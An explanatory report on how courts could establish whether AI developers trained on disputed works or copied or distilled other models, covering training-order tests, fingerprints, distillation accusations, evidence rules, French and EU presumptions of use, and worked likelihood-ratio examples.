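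The examiner takes a random sample of texts from the original run and calculates each one's reference ratio (its score under the suspect model minus its score under a reference model). The examiner then ranks the texts once by this ratio and once by position in the original run, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. If the suspect model is independent, the correlation should be close to zero.

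When the researchers tested models on their own training data, the correlation was usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. The number of standard deviations from zero is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of texts. With 100 texts, a correlation of 0.02 is 0.2 standard deviations from zero, which could easily happen by chance. With 78,000 texts of 64 tokens each, or about 5 million tokens, it is 5.6 standard deviations from zero, and the p-value is about 1 in 86 million.

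Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 public models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six. Four of the six were fine-tuned from the smallest Pythia model tested, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had badly damaged three of these four, raising their loss on the original data from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The other two were fine-tuned from OLMo models and still had p-values below 1 in 10,000.

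A lot of further training weakens the trace. One OLMo model had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the part of the run that the researchers tested, and they needed 64 million tokens of text to get a p-value below 1 in 10 billion. A second OLMo model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, and 256 million tokens of text gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000.

The test also exposed a probable error in a training record. The documentation for a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters lists its training data as a version of the Pile without duplicates. But the model's likelihoods matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Nobody had accused the developers of hiding anything, so this looks like a careless mistake.

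### What the test requires of the original developer

The original developer must have shuffled its data at random and kept a record of the order, or the seed and code needed to recreate it. It must also show the examiner at least some of that order. Developers may be reluctant because this would reveal training data that could expose them to copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only the order of harmless material, such as Wikipedia pages. An author who wants to trace a product back to a commercial model can't run the test without help from that model's developer.

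The p-value is also valid only if the order presented to the court is the real one. An accuser with access to the suspect model could sort some texts by how well that model predicts them and present the result as its training order. A commitment to the data order, lodged before the suspect model existed, would rule this out.

Even a genuine match identifies only a data order, which different sets of weights can share. The Pythia developers trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order, so a match alone may not show which of them someone copied. Someone could also produce a match without copying any weights, by training a new model on the published data in the published order.

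The examiner doesn't need the suspect model's token probabilities, because the researchers could estimate them well enough from its text answers. The test becomes much harder if the examiner can't query the model and has only text that it may have written. One version of the test looks for phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training run, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another compares the original model with copies whose last stretch of training used reshuffled data. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of trials. In tests on tiny models, this version stopped working once the suspect had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original run used.

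### Behavioural fingerprints

A behavioural fingerprint is a summary of how a model answers a fixed set of questions. It needs no training records, so outsiders can use it on almost any model. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked each model 20 questions four times. They used another program to turn the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then matched each result to the closest fingerprint in a collection covering 115 known models. This identified the right model 81% of the time, or 90% with a trained classifier, compared with less than 1% for guessing.

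These figures are impressive for checking whether a service is running the model it advertises, but they do not establish who copied whom. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 1.0 to 0.8 changed the fingerprint slightly more than the average switch to another model in the same family. Hu and colleagues therefore warn that distances between fingerprints "provide an incomplete basis for model identity".

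Every model tested was already in the collection. The method always returns the closest candidate, so it would also match a new, independently trained model to one in the collection. The 81% figure does not measure how often such a match would be misleading. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. A close fingerprint is therefore weak evidence of copying, but it is a good reason to ask for the weights or run the training-order test.

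### Evidence of distillation

Distillation leaves the new model with its own weights, so comparing parameters is no help. The fine-tuned models in the training-order study were all built from copied weights, and their results do not show how well the test would work on a distilled one. An accuser instead has to prove a chain of facts:

1. Someone collected answers from the original model.
2. That person was working for the accused developer.
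3. The developer trained on those answers.
4. It used them to train the particular model in dispute.

| Evidence | Usual holder | Links it bears on | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and query logs | Provider of the original model | 1 | Ordinary use, performance testing |
| Payment and network records | Provider, banks, resellers | 2 | Shared or resold accounts |
| Datasets, code and messages | Accused developer | 3, 4 | An experiment that never reached a product |
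| Research papers | Public | 1 to 4, for the model described | The company's product may differ |
| Telltale outputs | Anyone who queries the new model | 3, 4 | Web pages containing the original's answers |
| Watermarks in the answers | Provider, which holds the key | 3, 4 | Marked answers that users posted online |

The clearest public evidence comes from developers' own papers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents about distillation. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described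 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show distillation only for the models they describe, not that every Qwen model was trained on such data.

Provider logs can be extensive, but they end when the answer leaves the provider's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens of output, that would be 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pretrained V3. That share is a poor guide to the effect, since post-training uses far less data than pretraining and the university's project needed only 10,750 examples. Anthropic's logs cannot show whether a customer trained on the answers, threw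 them away or used them to compare Claude with its own model.

### Innocent explanations

Users noticed DeepSeek's V3 calling itself ChatGPT when it came out in December 2024. A model can do this because it was distilled from ChatGPT, or because it was trained on web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers. Such pages have been common since 2023, and many include answers in which ChatGPT gives its name. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and that 40% of models trained only on recent web pages do too. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would raise a 50% probability of distillation to only 67%.

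Shared phrasing and shared mistakes have the same weakness. A developer may also have downloaded a public collection of chatbot conversations, such as the Allen Institute's WildChat, which contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The developer may have hired contractors who pasted in a chatbot's answers instead of writing their own, or started from an open-weight model that someone else had distilled from another model. In each case the developer trained on another model's outputs, perhaps unknowingly, but did not query that model itself.

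An examiner can test for some of this with reference models. If models from several unaccused developers in the same period resemble the original just as closely, the resemblance probably comes from common web data. The accused developer's web data is also worth searching for the telltale phrases, if a court can obtain it.

Watermarks offer better proof, because training on watermarked answers can leave a detectable trace in the new model. A provider could choose marks at random, record the choice, and then add them only to the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. If the accused developer's model later responded to those marks but not to similar unused ones, this would link the model to the accounts. The model would be unlikely to have learned the marks from ordinary web text unless someone had posted the marked answers online.

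### The September 2026 advisory

US officials made accusations of distillation for months before they published a detailed list. In January 2025 OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence against DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). Toner (2026), a researcher who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the US Senate in April 2026 that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies. In July the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no public evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the accusation (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty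 Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*), but Anthropic, not OpenAI, has the relevant logs for Claude.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account so far.

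The advisory names the American models that each company allegedly used, the skills it wanted and the resellers and cloud services it used to get access. But the most detailed accusations, against DeepSeek and Moonshot, come without logs, account records or tests of the resulting models. Readers have to trust the agencies, which may have intelligence they can't publish.

Some details are also questionable. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either of those models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but they date this distillation to a period ending in mid-2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published under a permissive licence,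 so anyone can run it privately without leaving logs at OpenAI. The advisory also says that MiniMax used Anthropic's Claude Code to write and review software, which is different from training on its answers, although both would appear in Anthropic's logs. These problems do not refute the main accusation, but they are reasons to ask for separate evidence for each model.

Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* added a new accusation. It describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI calls the activity "consistent with" distillation and attributes part of it to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

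### The replies

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), that the accusations have "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, accused the United States of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies.

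The ministry's defence is mostly about whether distillation is wrong. The ministry does not address the listed models one by one or deny that the six companies trained on American models' answers. It also says that American companies' research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, but it does not name a report. It had made a similar claim in July, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

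Distillation is not illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. Whether a developer broke those terms may depend on who opened the accounts and what they agreed to. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the American companies face lawsuits over their own training data.

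### Who holds the logs

In a distillation dispute, the accuser holds most of the logs, whereas in most copyright disputes the accused developer holds the evidence. The accuser, which may be a commercial rival of the accused, can choose which accounts to mention and how to group them. Outsiders can't check whether the same method would also have flagged universities, resellers or ordinary software companies. Providers have legitimate reasons to withhold their logs, which contain customers' conversations and would show evaders how the provider detects them.

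A court could deal with both concerns by giving a neutral expert the provider's complete logs under a protective order, including those for accounts the provider had investigated and cleared. The expert could then estimate the attribution's false-positive rate. If the provider had regularly lodged hashes of the logs, these would show that it had not altered the logs after the dispute began.

The accused developer holds the evidence for the rest of the chain. If its post-training files contain thousands of answers that match the provider's logs word for word, links 1 and 3 are hard to dispute, and its training records can settle link 4. If the files contain no such answers, their absence helps the developer only to the extent that someone can check that the files are complete. American courts have little power to make a company in China produce these files and records, and China restricts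 giving data to foreign courts. An accusation may therefore rest on the provider's evidence alone for years.

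## Admitting and combining the evidence

In most disputes, no single log, bill or test result settles whether a developer used the data in question. A court has to decide which technical evidence to admit, and then how much several imperfect findings prove together.

### Admission in US courts

In US federal courts, expert testimony must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The Supreme Court added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text in 2023. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, many courts had treated the requirements as matters for the jury to weigh instead of conditions for admission.

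Judges assess a method's reliability using criteria from the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. They consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. No single criterion is decisive. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends on general acceptance.

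Judges can reach opposite conclusions under the same legal standard. Cen and colleagues report that two state courts applied *Frye*-based standards to TrueAllele, the DNA analysis program, and disagreed about whether defendants could see its source code. Inventors of tests for AI models often run the validation studies themselves, as TrueAllele's developer did, so a judge should ask whether anyone else has repeated those studies.

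Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party presents an AI program's output without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran the program but cannot explain it. The committee's example is a program that compares two works of art for similarity, which a copyright claimant might well want to use. In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's requirements to such output. Most commentators thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee shelved that draft and wrote another. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence.

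The new draft is not close to becoming law. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a more senior committee sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

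The delay matters little for the tests used in training-data disputes, because an expert will normally present them. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarizes an article in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable, and that the gap in the rules concerns other witnesses. An author who testified that a chatbot's output listed her novel as training data would fall into this gap. That output would be poor evidence anyway, because models often generate false statements about their own training.

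### Court-appointed experts

In US cases, each side usually hires its own experts. In many civil-law countries, such as Germany and France, the judge appoints one. German courts generally treat a report that one side has paid for as part of that side's argument. French judges may consider such a report but cannot base a decision on it alone. A French claimant can ask the court to appoint an expert before suing, which is useful when the developer may soon delete its logs.

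A neutral expert can examine weights and private data without showing them to a competitor. But if only one expert sees the evidence, mistakes are harder to catch. Cen and colleagues also warn that AI expertise is increasingly concentrated inside AI companies. The parties should therefore be able to question the expert and have their own specialists check the calculations.

US judges can appoint neutral experts too, though they rarely do. Mukherjee and Chang suggest appointing one when the developer's documents do not settle a dispute. The expert would test the model under seal and report the findings without revealing the weights.

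### Applying the criteria to a membership test

Suppose an expert wants to testify that a commercial model was trained on a particular novel. The expert relies on the reference ratio, which compares the model with one not trained on the novel.

The method meets the testing criterion through experiments such as the OLMo 2 twin study. Peer review is less reassuring, since some peer-reviewed benchmarks conflated whether a text was in the training data with when it was published. There is also no agreed standard for choosing the reference model or the held-out set.

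The error rate is the main difficulty. The twin study measured one for its own texts and small model, but nobody can measure it directly for this novel and a closed commercial model. Ertan and colleagues add that a cut-off chosen on one kind of text may not control false positives on another. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consider a secret risk score at sentencing even though nobody had validated the score on the state's population, but it required a written warning about the score's limits. With a similar warning, a jury would know to be careful but would still not know how often the test is wrong.

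Researchers also disagree about whether courts should accept membership inference. Ertan and colleagues, who apply *Daubert* to it, argue that a method is unreliable if the developer could defeat it by paraphrasing texts before training. This is a good reason not to clear a developer because of a negative result, but a weaker reason to reject a positive one, because paraphrasing hides training but does not make an unused text look used. Mukherjee and Chang would let courts consider membership tests as "corroborative, not dispositive".

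A judge would therefore have good grounds to reject this test if it were the only proof that the developer used the novel. The case for admitting a canary test is stronger, provided the owner lodged the randomly chosen string beforehand, because the test's false-positive rate is then known.

### What the expert should fix in advance

An expert who chooses the method after seeing the results can make weak evidence look strong. Mukherjee and Chang want experts to register their protocols in advance and make them reproducible. For a test of training data, the plan should cover:

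- **Hypotheses:** for example, that the developer trained version 3 on these articles, or that it trained only on other pages that quote them.
- **Texts:** the disputed and held-out texts, with hashes, and how the expert selected them.
- **Method:** the exact model version, the reference model and the formula for the score.
- **Threshold:** the result that will count as a match, and the result that will count against the claimant.
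- **Number of tests:** every combination of text, model and formula that the expert will try.

The threshold for each test should be stricter when an expert runs more tests. An expert who tries five formulas on each of four model versions runs 20 tests. To keep the overall chance of a false match at or below 5%, the expert can divide 5% by 20 and require a p-value of 0.25% or less in each test.

The expert should give the plan to the court and the other side before querying the model. The developer then has to raise any objection to the held-out set before it knows whether the result favours it.

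### Who has to prove what

The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court of it. A copyright claimant normally carries both on whether the developer copied the work.

Early in a case, fairly little evidence may be enough. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a claim survived partly because the plaintiff had found works through a website that searches training datasets. Copyright claimants have also traditionally had to show only that the works are similar and that there is a reasonable possibility the defendant had access to theirs. Mukherjee and Chang argue that AI developers can respond by demanding proof that the work was actually in the training data, which is much harder to provide.

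### When the records are missing

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when electronic records are lost, a party should have kept them for a lawsuit but did not take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace them.

If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the claimant present evidence about the loss to the jury. The judge may impose harsher sanctions only after finding that the party that lost the records intended to deprive the other side of them. The judge may then presume that the records were unfavourable to that party (an "adverse inference"), tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or even decide the case against that party.

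Without an adverse inference, a developer is better off deleting logs that would prove the claim against it. But honest companies lose records too, and a jury may mistake a routine deletion for an admission of guilt. The intent requirement gives careless developers considerable protection, but it also helps developers that can make deliberate deletion look routine.

Mukherjee and Chang think such sanctions are imposed too rarely to solve the problem, because the duty to preserve records often begins only when a party can foresee litigation. A developer also can't be sanctioned for destroying a manifest it never made. If a developer did delete data, the timing can be decisive. OpenAI deleted its pirated book datasets about a year before authors first sued it, whereas Meta deleted nine terabytes of pirate-library data about six days after the *Kadrey* plaintiffs sued.

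### The French bill

A presumption of use can help a claimant even when nobody has destroyed evidence. Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* explains that French senators proposed one after talks between rights holders and AI companies ended without an agreement. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes the bill's single article. In civil cases, a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if an indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

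The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) reports that a committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November. The full Assembly ran out of time the next day before reaching the bill, so the presumption is not yet law.

Supporters argue that claimants cannot enforce their rights if developers keep the training data secret. An editorial in a French law journal, *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), links this problem to the rights to property and to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The developer is also best placed to know what data it used.

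Critics object that a claimant would need too little evidence. *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) proposed requiring a set of serious and consistent indications instead of just one. The concern is reasonable, because if many authors run membership tests, some will get a match by chance even though the developer never used their books. Judges would have to decide whether one match is enough to make it plausible that the developer used a book.

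Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion article, argues that developers cannot provide the proof the bill demands, because they would have to prove a negative. The proof is possible for a developer with a complete and verified training transcript, since an expert could search the transcript for the work. But the demand is a serious problem for an honest developer with poor records, which might lose because it cannot show what it trained on.

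*Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) proposed exempting providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, but the committee rejected it. The exemption would have rewarded disclosure but left many authors without help, because the summaries the Act requires do not have to list individual works.

### The European Parliament's position

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution supporting a rebuttable presumption of use when a developer has not met its transparency duties. The resolution is not binding, and an EU-wide presumption would require legislation proposed by the European Commission.

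This approach is easier on an honest developer than the French bill, because the developer can avoid the presumption by disclosing what the law requires. The objection is that a missing disclosure is weak evidence that the developer trained on any particular work. A small company that filed an inadequate summary might have to prove that it did not train on a photograph it never used.

### A presumption for derived models

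Mukherjee and Chang propose a presumption for models built from other models. It would apply only after a court ruled that the original model's training infringed copyright. The claimant would then have to show that the disputed model depended materially on the original, for example because its developer started from the same weights or trained it largely on the original's answers.

The developer could prove that its model had an independent and lawful origin, using hashed manifests, licences and a record of which checkpoints came from which. Or it could show that it had removed the original's influence, either by retraining on clean data or by unlearning that independent auditors had checked. If it did neither, the court could order payments, have part of the model disabled or, in exceptional cases, have the whole model destroyed.

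An ordinary presumption under US Rule 301 shifts only the burden of production. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to shift the burden of persuasion too. They compare this with section 295 of US patent law, which can require a manufacturer to prove that it did not use a patented process. Section 295 also protects defendants, because the patent owner must first show a substantial likelihood that the manufacturer used the process, and must have made a reasonable effort to find out whether it did. This threshold is more demanding than the single indication in the French bill.

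The best argument for the proposal is that each new generation of models makes the original works harder to trace, while the developers know which models they built on. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the required court ruling and the chance to rebut answer the objection that the proposal would discourage innovation. These limits are less help to a small company that has built its product on someone else's open-weight model. The company may have excellent records of its own fine-tuning but no information about the original training data. Its only option might be to rebuild the product on another model.

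The presumption would also be rare for now because it requires that ruling. In *Bartz*, for instance, the judge found the training itself to be fair use, and the case later settled.

### A worked example

A cookery publisher alleges that a developer trained version 3 of its model on 2,000 recipe articles. The publisher's server logs show that the developer's crawler downloaded them. Developers discard much of what they crawl, so the judge starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) that the articles went into training.

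The publisher had hidden watermarks in the articles and lodged a record of them before publication. An expert tests the model according to a plan fixed in advance and finds a match. Suppose the match has a likelihood ratio of 73, the figure that Weinberg reports from a simulation. The calculation is:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 73 = 18.25

The odds are now about 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%, which would meet the civil standard of proof. With the ratio of about 15 that Weinberg's detailed results imply, the odds would be 3.75 to 1, or 79%, and the publisher would still win.

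The expert should report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the court. Testifying that the odds of use are 73 to 1 would be wrong, because that ignores everything else known about the case. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a ratio of 10 raises the probability of use to only about 9%, even though Weinberg cites a rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence.

The expert then applies a second formula to the same passages, using the same token probabilities. On its own, this test flags 80% of models trained on the articles and 8% of other models, a ratio of 10. Multiplying 18.25 by 10 would give odds of about 183 to 1, but that would count much of the same evidence twice. If the model assigned high probabilities to the marked passages by luck, both formulas would probably give a match.

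The correct ratio compares how often the second test gives a match among models that have already passed the first. The counts below are invented.

| | Trained on the articles | Not trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Match on the first test | 7,300 | 100 |
| Match on both tests | 6,570 | 75 |

Among models that pass the first test, 90% of those trained on the articles also pass the second, but so do 75% of those not trained on them. Passing the second test therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and it raises the odds that the model was trained on the articles from about 18 to 1 to about 22 to 1.

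An engineer's message that the recipes had survived filtering would add much more evidence, because a chance result in the watermark test could not have produced it. If such a message is ten times as likely when the developer used the articles as when it did not, the odds rise from about 18 to 1 to about 183 to 1.

#### If the logs are missing

Suppose instead that the publisher had not marked its articles, so the odds are still 1 to 4, and the developer cannot produce its training logs. If the developer is equally likely to lose logs whether or not they would hurt its case, the loss has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability therefore stays at 20%, and the publisher should lose.

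The result changes if an engineer deleted only these logs, the day after the publisher threatened to sue. If the judge considers this five times as probable if the developer used the articles than if it didn't, the odds that it used them rise to 1.25 to 1, or a 56% probability. The publisher narrowly wins on those odds alone, and a finding of intent would also allow the harsher sanctions under Rule 37(e).

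Under the French bill, the developer could lose even without any suspicious deletion. If the judge found that the crawler's visit made it plausible that the developer had used the articles, the developer would have to prove that it had not, and without logs it might be unable to. In that case it would lose despite an 80% chance that it had not used them.

#### If the transcript passes re-running

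In the earlier example with the watermark match and odds of about 18 to 1, the developer now produces a training transcript that does not include the articles. We assume that if the transcript is false, it is false in only one of its 100 segments. An auditor re-runs ten randomly chosen segments, and all pass.

A false transcript would pass this check 90% of the time. If a true one passes 98% of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 0.92, and the odds of use fall only slightly, to about 17 to 1. If the auditor instead re-runs every segment exactly, and a false transcript then has only a 1% chance of passing, the ratio is about 0.01. The probability of use falls to about 16%, and the publisher should lose.

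Before accepting that figure, the auditor should search the verified data for the watermarks, which may appear in copies of the articles from another website. In that case, the developer would have described its files truthfully but still trained on the publisher's text.

### Comparing the evidence

The ratings below assume that the examiner has the access each method requires. Ratings for tests of a model apply to positive results, since a negative result is usually much weaker evidence. "Concealing" means that the developer may have altered its records, rewritten the data or restricted the model's answers.

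| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main error | Cooperative developer | Careless developer | Concealing developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download logs and files | Acquisition, retention, date | Possession mistaken for training | Strong | Strong for what survives | Weak unless outside records agree |
| Manifests and training logs | Training, version, date | Missing or wrong entries | Strong | Moderate | Weak unless checked |
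| Compute provider's records | Place, date | No information about content | Strong | Strong | Strong if the provider is independent and the list of accounts complete |
| Re-running with a tolerance | Training, version | Small additions go unnoticed | Strong | Often impossible | Moderate |
| Exact re-running with a pre-commitment | Training, version, date | Unchecked steps | Strong | Often impossible | Strong for the steps checked |
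| Long verbatim passages | Training, version | Text came from another copy | Strong | Strong | Strong, but harder to obtain |
| Data attribution | Leads for a search | High scores for unused texts | Useful | Limited | Weak |
| Membership inference on one text | Training, version | Unknown false-positive rate | Weak to moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Dataset inference | Training on a collection | Poorly matched held-out set | Moderate | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
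| Random canaries and watermarks | Training on marked text | Too little marked text to detect | Strong | Strong | Strong if the mark survives |
| Comparison of weights | Descent from another model | Shared ancestor mistaken for copying | Strong | Strong | Strong if the weights are genuine |
| Training-order test | Descent from another model | Shared data order | Strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
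| Logs of queries to another model | Collection of its answers | Wrong account holder, or no training | Strong with training records | Moderate | Moderate for collection, weak for training |
| Missing records | Any claim the records would have settled | Carelessness mistaken for concealment | Rarely arises | Weak | Moderate, or strong with proof of intent |
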